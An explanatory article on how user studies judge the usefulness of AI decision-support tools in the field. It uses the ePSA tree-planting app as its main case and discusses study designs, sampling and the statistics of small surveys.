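# User studies of AI recommendations in the field: how usefulness is measured and what the results can show

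## What would make a field decision-support tool useful?

A field decision-support tool is software that recommends an action to a practitioner, who then decides what to do and acts outside a laboratory or office. For example, a forest officer picks a hillside for planting, an outreach worker picks the streets to visit, or an inspector picks the wells to sample. The software may draw on satellite images, past records and expert rules, and it usually presents its advice as a score, a ranked list or a mark on a map.

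Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems, usually judge such a tool with a user study. They ask a sample of its users whether it helps and, where they can, check whether it changed anyone's decisions. The organisation that pays for the tool normally wants to improve a downstream outcome, such as how many trees survive or how many people overdose, and that outcome may not improve even if users are satisfied with the tool.

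### From recommendation to outcome

Medical researchers call the path between the two the information value chain. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records during unscheduled care*, a systematic review, applies it to electronic health records. A clinician opens the record, retrieves some information, makes a decision and orders a test or a drug, and the patient may then do better. Each step depends on the one before but doesn't always follow from it, and each has its own measures. None of the evaluations in the review started from a theory of this kind, so there was little basis for choosing what to measure.

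A tool that recommends actions in the field needs a slightly longer chain, because its advice can be wrong and its users can dislike it. Tree planting gives a concrete version:

1. The recommendation is sound. The suggested hillside really does suit trees better than the alternatives.
2. The user sees and understands it. The app opens, the score arrives before the planting season, and the officer knows what "medium suitability" means.
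3. The user values it. Perceived usefulness, how far users say that a tool helps them do their job, belongs here.
4. The decision changes. An officer who had picked one place moves to another after seeing the recommendation (a site change).
5. The action follows. A crew plants the new site, with the right saplings, while the rains last.
6. The outcome improves. More trees survive than would have survived at the first site.

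People call a tool useful when it succeeds at any of these links, and they often do not say which one they mean. A modeller who reports high accuracy means the first, while a questionnaire measures the third. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which concerns software that advises clinicians, lists changed decisions as one benefit and something close to perceived usefulness as another. It recommends counting changed decisions rather than appropriate ones because changes are easier to measure. This is sensible, but the count would include an officer who left a good site for a bad one.

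Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six links holds 80 percent of the time once the previous one has held. The whole chain then holds in 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, of cases. A survey at the third link could therefore find 80 percent of users pleased with a tool that improves the outcome only about a quarter of the time. A single weak link also limits the benefit, however well the later links hold. If the tool changes only one decision in twenty, then at most one in twenty can lead to a better outcome, even with perfect planting and weather.

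Real cases do not always run in this order. An officer may follow advice that seems worthless because a superior insists on it, skipping the third link, and another may treasure an app for its maps and never look at the score. The fourth link is harder to skip, and decision theory explains why. *The medium, the message and the measure*, a review of telehealth, defines the value of information as a difference between two expected utilities (an expected utility is the benefit of a course of action after weighting by how likely it is):

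value of information = expected utility of the new course of action − expected utility of carrying on as before

Suppose an officer has 5,000 saplings to plant, and 40 percent would survive at the officer's first choice of site but 60 percent would survive at the site the tool recommends. Moving yields 3,000 living trees instead of 2,000, so the recommendation is worth 1,000 trees, minus the effort of consulting the tool. If the officer had already planned to use the better site, the recommendation would add no trees. Over many sites, the average gain is the share of officers who move multiplied by the average gain per move. If one in ten officers moves and each move saves 1,000 trees, the tool is worth an average of 100 trees per site.

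An obvious objection is that confirmation is useful too. It can save a second visit, or give a junior officer something to show a senior one. The telehealth review allows for such benefits, since it says that when a video consultation conveys the same information as a visit in person, any difference in value lies in things like the cost of the transaction. These benefits are real for the officer, but they do not increase the number of trees on the hillside.

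### How ePSA scores a hillside

Rana and Varshney (2020), in *Planting trees at the right places*, described a tool that illustrates the whole chain. Pushpendra Rana is an officer of the Indian Forest Service, and Lav Varshney was then at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Their e-Plantation Site Assistant (ePSA) is a mobile app for forest staff in Himachal Pradesh, a mountainous state in northern India. They estimated that the state had spent about $248 million since 2002 on planting programmes covering about 237,000 hectares. Planting there has not on average raised forest canopy cover, according to *Limited effects of tree planting on forest canopy cover and rural livelihoods*.

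Rana and Varshney first tried to train a machine-learning model to identify good sites from past plantings, but the official records covered only the sites that rangers had chosen, so the model had no examples of rejected sites. The records also lacked coordinates, and the researchers worried that officials might game the system by leaving out certain areas. Rana and Varshney therefore relied mostly on rules from forestry science and forestry staff, and used machine learning for only a small part of the tool.

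The first step was to divide the state into 795,826 square cells, each 265 metres on a side, or about 7 hectares. A cell that size should contain an average planting in the state, which covers 3 to 5 hectares.

Exclusion rules then remove land where nobody should plant: grassland, alpine pasture, snow, farmland, roads, the trans-Himalayan zone, and forest that many nearby villages use heavily. The rules also remove "natural blanks", ground that has long been bare because the local environment prevents tree growth. Rana and Varshney identified these blanks from changes in tree density between 2001 and 2019.

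Each remaining cell gets an expert score from a rubric whose weights add up to 90. The share of the cell that already has open forest (10 to 40 percent canopy) or moderately dense forest (40 to 70 percent) has a weight of 50, on the reasoning that existing trees show where trees can grow. A cell with 50 percent open forest and 40 percent moderately dense forest therefore earns 45 points for its forest share. Recent changes in forest cover have a weight of 16, soil depth 6, distance from the nearest village 5 and soil carbon 4. Slope, elevation and the direction the slope faces have 3 each.

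A second score comes from a model that Rana and Varshney trained using XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They used data on 16,674 compartments, the smallest units of forest management, to predict which ones lost tree cover between 2003 and 2015. The model's precision was 0.63, meaning 63 percent of the compartments it flagged had lost cover, and its recall was 0.57, meaning it caught 57 percent of those that had. It is a modest predictor of past deforestation. Neither score is based on records of what happened to planted saplings.

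The final score combines the two:

final score = 0.9 × expert score + 0.1 × machine-learning score

A cell that scores 60 from the rules and 30 from the machine-learning model gets a total of 57, which counts as medium suitability. Totals above 70 count as high, those above 40 as medium, those above 0 as low, and 0 as largely unsuitable. On this 100-point scale, the machine-learning score can change the total by at most 10 points.

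The proper way to set weights such as 0.9 and 0.1 is to try many combinations and keep the one that best predicts where trees grow. Rana and Varshney say they could not do this because somebody would have had to plant the trees and watch them. Instead, they tried every weighting in steps of ten percentage points and compared the share of the state that fell into each class with the Indian Forest Service's own assessment of the state's land. Five of their eleven weightings show how the shares changed.

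| Share of the state (%), by weight on rules / machine learning | 100 / 0 | 90 / 10 | 80 / 20 | 50 / 50 | 0 / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High suitability | 1.37 | 1.68 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Medium suitability | 11.92 | 14.15 | 16.75 | 22.05 | 27.57 |
| Low suitability | 18.48 | 15.71 | 14.31 | 9.37 | 3.57 |
| Largely unsuitable | 68.22 | 68.46 | 68.46 | 68.46 | 68.46 |

The 90/10 split matched the official figures best. But the unsuitable share barely changes across weightings, so the weights mainly affect how the remaining third divides into low, medium and high. Matching totals is also a weak check on a tool meant to pick places, since two maps could each put 1.68 percent of the state in the top class without having any of those cells in common. The official figures also came from the same profession as the rules, so they are not a fully independent check.

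### What thirty forest officials said

In September 2020, Rana and Varshney conducted a phone survey of 30 forest officials, chosen at random from the staff who had together made 201 site assessments with the ePSA app. They asked what the officials liked about ePSA, whether its recommendations matched field conditions, what its main weaknesses were, and what would make people use it more. The officials were not told Rana's identity during the interviews, and none of them worked directly under Rana. Rana and Varshney believe this kept the answers free of bias.

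Twenty-six officials agreed with the recommendations and four disagreed, an agreement rate of 86.67 percent with a wide margin of error because the sample is so small. The paper describes the same 26 people in three ways: they "fully agreed" with the suggestions, they were "satisfied", and they found the recommendations very useful for selecting the right site. These are different claims. For example, an official who already knows that a slope is rocky can agree with the app without finding it useful.

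Much of the praise had little to do with choosing sites. Officials liked uploading photographs in one go, getting coordinates automatically and showing higher officers what land they had. This may also lead to better planting if the higher officers use the information in their decisions. One forest guard in the satisfied group, from Bijlidhar, reported that the app kept rating the local sites unsuitable although deodar (Himalayan cedar) was doing well on the other side. The guard had learned of the app only after the planting was over, when it was too late to change the location.

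All four who disagreed said that ePSA had rejected land they thought was good. A guard at Sangholi estimated that about 90 percent of one rejected site was plantable, with rocks only towards one side. At Gharanu, the guard argued that the land had once carried chir pine and could do so again. The divisional forest officer at Kunihar, who had picked a site before the app's launch, said it was fit for planting now that lantana, an invasive shrub, was gone. The guard at Aund complained that ePSA gave high ratings to places that already had good tree cover and low ratings to places without it. A rubric that assigns 50 of its 90 points to existing forest would produce roughly this pattern. The Aund guard also reported good tree survival on sites that the app rated unsuitable, which was one of the few remarks in the survey about how planted trees had fared.

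The app also drew practical complaints because it crashed while loading photographs and needed a connection that remote forest may not have. Officials asked for an offline version and a wider map view, and some wanted the app to use the department's historical file for each compartment. Some suggested using it about two months before planting, when a score could still affect the planting.

The paper reports less about what officials did than about what they thought. Staff had assessed 201 of the 1,546 sites for the 2020 monsoon season, or 13 percent, which Rana and Varshney interpret as avoidance of the tool. ePSA rated about two-thirds of the 1,546 sites as unsuitable or of low suitability, but in many cases officials continued to plant in unsuitable places. The paper reports that officials shifted their planting at 11 sites, but not how many sites could have shifted or how anyone established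 that the app was the reason. If all 11 were among the 201, they make up about 5 percent of the assessed sites and 0.7 percent of the season's total, though a proper measure of switching would count only the cases where ePSA and the officer differed.

Eos' *The limits to tree planting in the Indian Himalayas* (2023) discusses ePSA and a follow-up paper by Rana and colleagues but gives no figure for changed sites. By 2026 Rana had a successor to ePSA, a chatbot named WhereToPlant that rates saplings' chances of survival on about 795,000 seven-hectare tiles. Mongabay-India's *A machine learning powered chatbot to guide tree plantation in the Himalayas* (2026) reports that it guided site selection for more than 500 of the roughly 3,000 hectares that the forest department planted in the 2025 monsoon. That is about 17 percent of the area, compared with the 13 percent of sites that staff assessed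 with ePSA in its first season. But "guided" does not distinguish planting that moved because of the chatbot from planting that would have gone to the same place anyway.

### Agreement with one's own rules

Nine-tenths of an ePSA score comes from foresters' rules, and foresters also judged the score. They would probably have agreed with much of it even if it taught them nothing. A high agreement rate may therefore mean that the recommendations are sound, or that they are redundant, and a tool that only confirms foresters' choices doesn't change what they do in the field.

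How redundant ePSA was depends on whether its users already applied the rules it contains. These are the profession's rules, but an individual guard may not follow them. A guard at Mangwal said in the survey, "We also do not pay attention to site factors while planting trees." Rana described the same thing to Mongabay-India. Money passes from the division to the range and then to the beat, the smallest patrol area, where the choice of site is "an ad-hoc decision", and most officers move on within three or four years. A newcomer to a beat could learn some of the department's accumulated knowledge from the app. Agreement with ePSA would then partly reflect learning, which is worth much more than recognition of familiar rules. The survey cannot separate the two because it collected opinions afterwards and did not record where each official would have planted without the score.

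The other complication is that ePSA gave poor ratings to most of the season's sites, yet 26 of 30 officials said it was right. Most likely, they agreed about the land and planted on it anyway. Only 1.68 percent of the state rates as highly suitable, and Rana and Varshney point out that the department judges its staff by the number of trees and hectares they plant. They add that some rangers have an economic interest in planting over other forest work. An officer with a quota and no good land can accept the assessment and still send the crew out. In that case the chain breaks after the third link, and better scoring would not fix it.

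WhereToPlant's users post the bot's analysis to a WhatsApp group with photographs of the site and say whether they agree, and Rana's team feeds their answers back into the model. This should improve the predictions when users know the ground better than the satellite data shows it, as the guard at Aund may have done. But if their answers reflect habit, the model would learn to recommend what they already do, and agreement would rise with no change in how many saplings survive.

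## What kinds of user study are there, and what can each answer?

The phone survey of ePSA's users is one kind of user study. HCI researchers mostly choose among five designs, which test different steps from recommendation to outcome.

| Design | What participants do | Typical output | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability test with thinking aloud | Carry out set tasks and voice their thoughts | List of faults, completion times, error rates | Whether users see and understand the advice | Soundness of the advice, real decisions, action, outcome |
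| Interview or contextual inquiry | Explain their work, ideally while doing it | Themes and quotations | Whether users value the advice, and why | Soundness, real decisions, action, outcome |
| Experiment on prepared cases | Decide the same kinds of case with and without the tool | Difference in choices or accuracy | Whether the advice changes decisions | Action, outcome, and soundness if the advice is simulated |
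| Survey of existing users | Answer questions about a tool they have used | Percentages and ratings | Perceived usefulness | Everything else, except as users remember it |
| Field deployment with logs | Use the tool in their own work | Counts of use, sometimes choices before and after advice | Whether people consult the tool, and sometimes whether they follow it | Soundness and outcome, unless somebody checks the results on the ground |

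### Watching people and asking them

In a usability test, a researcher watches someone attempt a set of tasks. If the participant also thinks aloud, saying what they are looking at and what they expect to happen, the researcher can hear a misunderstanding as it arises. The usual results are a ranked list of problems for developers to fix, or measurements such as completion time and error rate (Greenberg and Buxton, 2008, *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*). An hour of testing with a few forest guards might have revealed that ePSA crashed while loading photographs, and shown whether guards took "medium suitability" as permission to plant. A test in an office with a good connection would have missed the lack of signal in remote forest.

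Interviews are better for finding out why people want a tool or distrust it. In contextual inquiry, the researcher talks to practitioners while they do the job, so that they don't have to describe it from memory. Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Social Service with AI*, simulated this with 24 practitioners from a family-service agency in Southeast Asia. The prototype they tried, which another 27 practitioners had helped to design, turned case notes into reports, assessments and plans for helping a client. The 24 practitioners brought anonymised files from recent clients, tried the prototype on them in small groups and explained their thinking.

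The real files made the sessions more realistic. Workers said they could paste some of the reports straight into their records, and a worker without formal training in cognitive behavioural therapy said a generated plan offered "some idea where to start". But the researchers asked everyone to imagine using the tool in their work. Nobody took a plan to a client, so the sessions could not show whether the tool would change what clients received.

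Even experts can misjudge what they would do. For *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues asked four airline pilots how they would respond if a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The pilots said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or turn back to Tenerife, because they preferred to stay in Europe. When 32 other pilots faced the same emergency in a flight simulator, 31 of them diverted to Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer. Seven of the eight pilots who had no AI support also chose Casablanca, so the AI tool's advice does not explain the difference.

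A survey of existing users, such as the one for ePSA, can reach more people than interviews. It is a reasonable way to measure perceived usefulness, often with a standard questionnaire scale. Respondents can also report that a tool changed their decisions, but these reports depend on their memory and on their idea of what they would have done without it.

Surveys of people who have not yet used a tool are even weaker evidence. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19 doctors before designing a display for emergency care, and 17 wanted it to recommend interventions. In the later experiment, 12 of the 35 participants said they had ignored the recommendations. The two groups were different, but the contrast suggests that people's requests for a feature may not predict whether they will use it.

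### How experiments isolate the effect of advice

In an experiment, the researcher controls who sees the advice, so the results can show whether it changes decisions. Participants usually read or listen to vignettes, which are short written or recorded cases, and say what they would do in each. A forestry vignette might contain a map, photographs and soil data for two hillsides. If the researcher knows which hillside is better, the experiment can also show whether the advice improved decisions.

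In a between-subject comparison, each participant uses only one version of the tool, and the researcher compares the groups. In a within-subject comparison, each participant uses every version. *Some Whys and Hows of Experiments in Human–Computer Interaction* (Hornbæk, 2013) reports that 60 percent of 73 sampled HCI studies used within-subject designs and 32 percent between-subject. Within-subject designs need fewer people because differences between participants, such as how cautious they are, do not get mixed up with differences between versions.

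However, people improve with practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool has no effect, but foresters choose the better site 10 percentage points more often in the second half of a session because they have warmed up. If everyone works unaided first and with the tool second, the tool appears to add 10 points. Counterbalancing solves this by varying the order. Half of the foresters start with the tool instead, and it appears to lower their score by 10 points, so the average effect across two equal groups is zero. For three versions, researchers can use a Latin square, in which one group follows the order ABC, another BCA, and a third CAB, so that every version appears once in every position.

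Counterbalancing does not remove learning that carries over more strongly in one order of conditions than in the other. A forester who has seen ePSA mark down a site with shallow soil may apply the same rule later without the app. This would raise the unaided score and make the tool look less helpful than it is. Participants who see every version may also guess what the researcher is comparing. A between-subject design avoids both problems but needs more participants.

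Researchers can simulate an AI's advice instead of using a working model. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person plays the part of the software. Researchers can also write the recommendations in advance and decide how many will be wrong. Simulation lets them study how people handle bad advice, which a good model might give too rarely to observe. It can't show whether a real tool would give sound advice, and people might respond differently to a tool that was right more or less often.

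Many experiments use tasks far removed from the participants' jobs. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed over 80 papers that tested how people make decisions with AI. The tasks included predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, counting jellybeans in a picture and recommending medicine for aliens. The task closest to choosing a planting site was probably predicting whether spruce-fir forest covered an area. Lai and colleagues point out that lay people can do artificial tasks and that such tasks help researchers control confounding factors, but that the results may not generalise to real applications.

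### Pilots and doctors deciding under pressure

Zhang and colleagues ran a between-subject experiment on a task from their participants' own profession. The 32 pilots in the simulator used a system that helps a crew choose another airport when a flight cannot reach its destination. It had four versions, with eight pilots assigned to each:

- recommended airports once an emergency occurred
- continuous hints about possible problems at nearby airports, without recommendations
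- hints during normal flight, followed by recommendations in an emergency
- a plain table of airport information, with no AI support

The recommendations came from a weighted scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, so the system was more like ePSA than a modern AI model.

Each pilot went through three scenarios while thinking aloud. In the last, Hamburg's airport had closed, and the system recommended Hanover without considering that other diverted flights would fill it up. Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without thinking of the traffic. So did one of the eight with the plain table, four with hints and three with both. The groups were very small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the sixfold ratio between recommendations and the plain table runs from 0.92 to 39. Still, the direction of the difference is worrying for anyone who equates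 following advice with making good decisions.

In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the system's main value was its quick overview of information, which even the plain table provided. A researcher who had collected only opinions would have learned that the system was popular, but not what happened at Hanover.

The experiment was realistic in that its participants were professionals, its simulator had physical controls, and its scenarios were based on real incidents or checked with pilots. But it left out some of the usual cockpit tools and the second pilot, who might have mentioned the traffic. Participants also only had to announce an airport, not land there. The researchers built the error into the scenario on purpose, so six out of eight is not an estimate of how often pilots would follow bad advice at work.

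Mastrianni and colleagues used a within-subject design to study an even more hurried decision. They recruited 35 doctors and other medical providers from six US health systems to judge 12 recorded vignettes based on past cases at a children's hospital. Participants had the length of each recording plus 30 seconds to decide whether the injured child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

Each participant saw three cases without AI, three with a display that summarised the patient's condition, and six with the same display plus recommendations. The researchers counterbalanced the order of these conditions. They simulated the AI and assigned each participant 12 recommendations, nine correct and three wrong.

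The analysis excluded one participant who had trouble with the videos. The other 34 each made two decisions in each of 12 cases, for a total of 816 decisions. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no AI. The summary alone made no statistically significant difference compared with no AI, and neither did adding recommendations to the summary. The experiment is therefore evidence that the full display helps, but it can't separate the recommendations' contribution from the summary's.

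The timing of the recommendations makes their contribution look smaller. They appeared only at the end of the recording, and in 134 of the 408 decisions assigned to that condition, the participant had already moved on to the next case. Participants changed a wrong answer to a right one only 15 times after a correct recommendation appeared.

This experiment kept the time pressure and professional knowledge but removed the team and patient. It also focused on borderline cases, where advice might matter most, so the benefit could be smaller over an ordinary month of patients. The answer key had limits too. For transfusions, two physicians had reviewed each chart and agreed on what the patient needed. For neurosurgery, the correct answer was what the hospital had done, so a participant could score well by reproducing past practice.

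Researchers disagree about how much this loss of realism matters. Hornbæk cites work in organisational psychology that found little difference between laboratory and field results, and other work that found many differences. For a field tool, the results probably differ widely, because a lost connection, a late delivery of saplings or an officer's quota can prevent a planting recommendation from being carried out.

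### What a deployment reveals

In a field deployment, practitioners use the tool in their real work over days or months. Software can log when they open it and, if the researchers plan for this, what the practitioners chose before and after seeing the advice. *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026) has some features of such a study. CAIA is an AI assistant for counsellors who advise clients by email. It summarises messages, maps the client's relationships, and suggests hypotheses and next steps.

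Over four weeks, 34 professional counsellors in Germany used CAIA in 36 email conversations with 13 trained students, who played clients based on case descriptions. Using students let the researchers study a sensitive service without exposing people in distress to an untested tool, and the counsellors could work at their own pace. But the students may not have written as real clients would, and the counsellors worked outside their usual platforms.

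CAIA generated 1,257 outputs. Three counsellors declined tracking, and the other 31 opened CAIA's panels 1,128 times. They opened suggestions for next steps most often (190 times), followed by hypotheses (178). At least one panel was open in 53 percent of the sessions in which they typed a reply.

The counsellors' comments were less favourable, with 25 positive and 33 negative. The map of the client's relationships accounted for nearly 12 percent of panel openings, yet 14 of the 15 comments about it were negative, partly because it assigned people the wrong roles. Opening a panel is therefore weak evidence that its contents are useful. Counsellors also tended to open panels in the order they appeared on the screen, which suggests that some counsellors were just looking around. Steigerwald and colleagues acknowledge that they studied acceptance rather than effectiveness, so whether CAIA improves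 counselling remains untested.

Some problems only appear once a tool is used in a real workplace. *Three Contexts for Evaluating Organizational Usability* distinguishes a system's fit with its users, which researchers can largely test in a laboratory, from its fit with the organisation and the environment, which they can only test during real work. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using a Google system to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They found many problems with the system's fit with the organisation and the environment.

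The system had performed very well on collections of existing images. In the clinics, nurses often took the photographs in poorly lit rooms, and the system rejected about 21 percent of the 1,838 images from the first six months as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections held up the queue. A referral could also mean a long trip to a hospital, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study because they feared it would cause unnecessary hardship. An accuracy test on good images could not have revealed these problems. For many patients the process failed before the system gave any advice, much as it did for the forest guard who learned of ePSA after the planting was over.

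Field studies have their own distortions. *Into the Wild* (Brown, Reeves and Sherwood, 2011) reports a "trial of trials" that examined how researchers and participants behave in field trials. Participants adjusted their behaviour to fit the investigators' expectations, an effect known as demand characteristics. The results also depended on how the investigators ran the trial, and could rest on only some participants' insights.

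The CAIA logs may contain some of this behaviour. The researchers had asked counsellors to explore the tools and leave feedback in a notes panel, and counsellors went straight from the suggestions to that panel 26 times, far more often than chance would predict. Some of the recorded activity was therefore probably done for the study. Similarly, a forest guard who knows that headquarters can see the ePSA log might open the app at every site but still plant where they had already intended to.

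### How much evidence does a new tool need?

A long deployment is expensive, and a study of outcomes can take years. Klasnja, Consolvo and Pratt (2011), in *How to evaluate technologies for health behavior change in HCI research*, argue that researchers should not have to show that a new health technology changes behaviour, because this is often infeasible and is unnecessary for a meaningful contribution to HCI, especially at an early stage. They recommend testing the specific strategy that a technology uses, such as getting people to monitor themselves, and studying closely how people experience it. For a planting app, researchers might test whether officers who see a score consider sites they would otherwise have overlooked, which they could do without waiting for trees to grow.

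Greenberg and Buxton also object to routine usability testing of early designs. They compare an early design to a sketch, which has gaps because its purpose is to help people explore an idea. Testing it as if it were nearly finished can turn up so many faults that designers abandon a promising idea. Users may also reject something unfamiliar that they would welcome later. Hornbæk, who generally favours experiments, agrees that many engineering contributions deserve publication without an evaluation.

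There is also a scientific objection, which is that researchers often set up a situation that favours their new design and then show that it works better there, according to Greenberg and Buxton. They call the result an existence proof, because it establishes only that the design works better in at least one case. It would be surprising if a researcher couldn't find such a case. Replications that might reveal the design's limits are hard to publish.

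These are good reasons not to demand an outcome trial of every prototype. But while it is too early to test whether a tool improves outcomes, its designers can't claim that it does. The ePSA survey supports the claim that most of the officials agreed with the app's ratings, but the broader claim that the app helps people choose the right site needs other evidence. ePSA was also well past the early design stage by then, since staff were using it on real sites, where bad advice could have meant losing a season's saplings.

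Medical researchers evaluate AI tools in stages, so that the evidence grows as more people come to depend on them. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers the stage between tests on existing data and large comparative trials, when a small number of clinicians use a system in the care of real patients. Under the guideline, researchers should report how clinicians used the system, how far they agreed with it, whether it changed their minds, what errors occurred and how the system itself changed during the study. This information can expose problems before they ruin a large trial or harm more patients, but the guideline does not set a standard that the system must meet.

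A staged evaluation of ePSA could begin by checking whether more trees survived on sites that ePSA scores higher, using past plantings with records of exact location and tree survival. Guards could then take part in a counterbalanced experiment, choosing between mapped sites both with and without the app. If the scores improved their choices, one forest division could use ePSA for a monsoon season, with guards entering their preferred site before seeing its rating. A randomised trial that counted surviving trees would make sense only if enough guards then changed where they planted.

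## Who should take part, and how many?

Researchers study a few people to learn about a larger group, called the target population. For ePSA, this might be everyone who uses or could use the app to choose planting sites, which Rana and Varshney put at about 1,000 people. How people come to take part in a study often matters more than how many do, because a large sample that doesn't represent the target population gives a precise estimate for the wrong group.

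### Who ends up in the sample

Researchers draw participants from a sampling frame, the list of people they can reach, such as a staff directory or a log of app accounts. In a random sample, they invite people from the list at random, which justifies reporting a margin of error. In a convenience sample, they take whoever is easy to find, such as the officers at a training day. Researchers can use a convenience sample to discover that an app crashes, but not to estimate percentages for the whole department.

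The ePSA survey sampled at random, but only from the 201 people who had tried the app, which excluded the other 800 or so intended users. Rana and Varshney attribute the low number to COVID-19 restrictions, which delayed the launch, and they do not believe that the 201 differ systematically from the rest. But the officials who avoided the app probably think less of it than those who used it, so the survey is better evidence about early users than about the department.

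A survey of current users has a similar problem, called survivorship bias, because it leaves out people who stopped using the tool. Suppose 100 officers install an app and 60 of them soon stop using it. If 90 percent of the remaining 40 find it useful but only 20 percent of the 60 did, a survey of current users would give a figure of 90 percent, while the figure for everyone who tried the app would be 48 percent. To avoid this, researchers can sample from the list of everyone who ever received the tool and make an extra effort to reach those who stopped using it.

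It also matters whether the sample is drawn from a list of people or a list of events. Rana and Varshney give 201 as the number of both users and assessed sites, and they call the survey's 30 cases both officials and "queried locations". If they drew the sample from a list of assessments, an officer who had assessed ten sites was about ten times as likely to get a call as one who had assessed a single site. Enthusiasts would then be over-represented even though the draw was random.

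Finally, some people who are invited do not answer. Rana and Varshney do not report a response rate for the survey. If they had called 45 officials to get 30 interviews, the share of the 45 who agreed with ePSA could be anywhere from 58 percent (26 of 45) to 91 percent (41 of 45), depending on what the other 15 thought. Non-response distorts the result little when people miss a call because they are out on patrol, but more when they ignore it because they gave up on the app after it crashed.

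### How much can 26 out of 30 tell us?

Another sample of 30 officials would probably have produced a different agreement rate, so the figure of 86.67 percent is less precise than it looks. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the survey many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 75 to 99 percent here. It works badly for small samples with lopsided answers. Had all 30 officials agreed, it would have given an interval of zero width, as though the survey had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this:

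(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (26/30), n is the sample size (30) and z is 1.96. The result is about 70 to 95 percent.

This calculation assumes a very large population, but the survey reached 30 of only 201 users, leaving fewer opinions to estimate. The finite population correction accounts for this by multiplying the standard error by √((201 − 30)/(201 − 1)), or about 0.92, which narrows the interval from about 24 percentage points to 22 or 23. The precision therefore still depends mostly on the sample size of 30, even though that is 15 percent of all users.

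All of this relies on the random draw. Without it, the data show only that 26 users agreed and four did not, with the views of the other 171 unknown. If all 171 disagreed, the true rate would be 26 out of 201, or 13 percent. If they all agreed, it would be 197 out of 201, or 98 percent. These are worst-case bounds, which require no assumptions about the users nobody asked.

| Group and assumption | Possible agreement rate |
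|---|---|
| Random sample from a very large population | about 70 to 95% |
| Random sample from 201 users | about 72 to 94% |
| 201 users, no assumption about the 171 not asked | 13 to 98% |
| 1,000 intended users, no assumption about the 970 not asked | 3 to 99.6% |

The first two ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, and the last two are absolute limits. The limits allow for all 171 remaining users disagreeing, which is very unlikely. But a researcher who reports a narrow interval from a convenience sample is assuming that the people who were easy to reach resemble everyone else, and should justify that assumption. None of these ranges accounts for officials who told the interviewer something other than what they thought.

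### Practitioners or crowd workers?

Practitioners are busy and scarce, so many researchers instead recruit crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks on online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tested whether people follow an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of them used lay people or crowd workers. The 22 studies averaged about 309 participants, roughly ten times as many as the experiments with pilots and doctors described earlier.

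Crowd workers can reasonably stand in for people meeting an unfamiliar screen. Testing with them could show whether people misunderstand the colours on a suitability map, or whether a written reason makes a score easier to remember. They are a poor substitute for a forest guard deciding whether to abandon a hillside, because they do not know the land and have no planting quota to meet. In about half of the studies in the review, the researchers acknowledged that they had recruited lay people or used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

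Crowd workers and forest officers may also differ in how readily they follow advice. Raees and Papangelis note that people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely more heavily on AI, especially when the task is complex. Rana and Varshney expect forest officers to put their own judgement first, since people in prestigious professions are the most likely to do so. If both are right, an experiment with crowd workers would overestimate how often officers follow the app.

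The practitioners in a study may not represent other practitioners either. Officers who volunteer for a technology study may be unusually keen on technology, and those in one district may have different land and different superiors from those in the next. The participants' country also matters. Linxen and colleagues (2021) found that 73 percent of study findings at CHI, a major HCI conference, between 2016 and 2020 came from Western samples, which represent less than 12 percent of the world's population. A design rule from those studies might not suit a guard in the Himalayas with an unreliable connection.

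A sensible compromise is to fix confusing wording and layouts with crowd workers' help, and save practitioners' time for questions that depend on their knowledge.

### How many people does it take to find a problem?

The right number of participants depends on what the researchers want to know. Finding faults can take very few. If each user has a probability p of running into a particular fault, the probability that at least one of n users runs into it is:

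1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each user has a 31 percent chance of finding a given fault, an average that Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer reported in 1993, five users find about 84 percent of the faults. The popular advice to test with five people comes from this result.

The average can conceal large differences between faults. Suppose half of an app's faults each affect 60 percent of users and the other half each affect only 2 percent. The average is still 31 percent, but five users would find nearly all of the common faults and about a tenth of the rare ones, or 54 percent overall. A study needs 32 users to have an 80 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one user in twenty. If all five testers work near a town with good reception, p is zero for any fault that appears only without a signal, so adding more testers like them will not reveal it.

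The number of problems that five users find also depends on chance. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the Five-User Assumption*, tested 60 users and repeatedly drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99 percent of the known problems, while others found only 55 percent. The worst group of ten found 80 percent, and the worst group of twenty found 95 percent. Five people are enough for a quick round of fixes, especially if the team plans another round, but they are a weak basis for saying that few problems remain.

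Showing that a problem is rare takes far more people than finding a common one. Suppose 30 officers use an app and none of them gets a dangerous recommendation, such as planting on a slope that is about to slide. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰. This equals 5 percent when p is 9.5 percent, so 9.5 percent is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n after n trials without a failure, which gives 10 percent here. Across the 1,546 sites of the 2020 season, a 10 percent failure rate would mean about 155 dangerous recommendations. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take about 300 trials without a failure.

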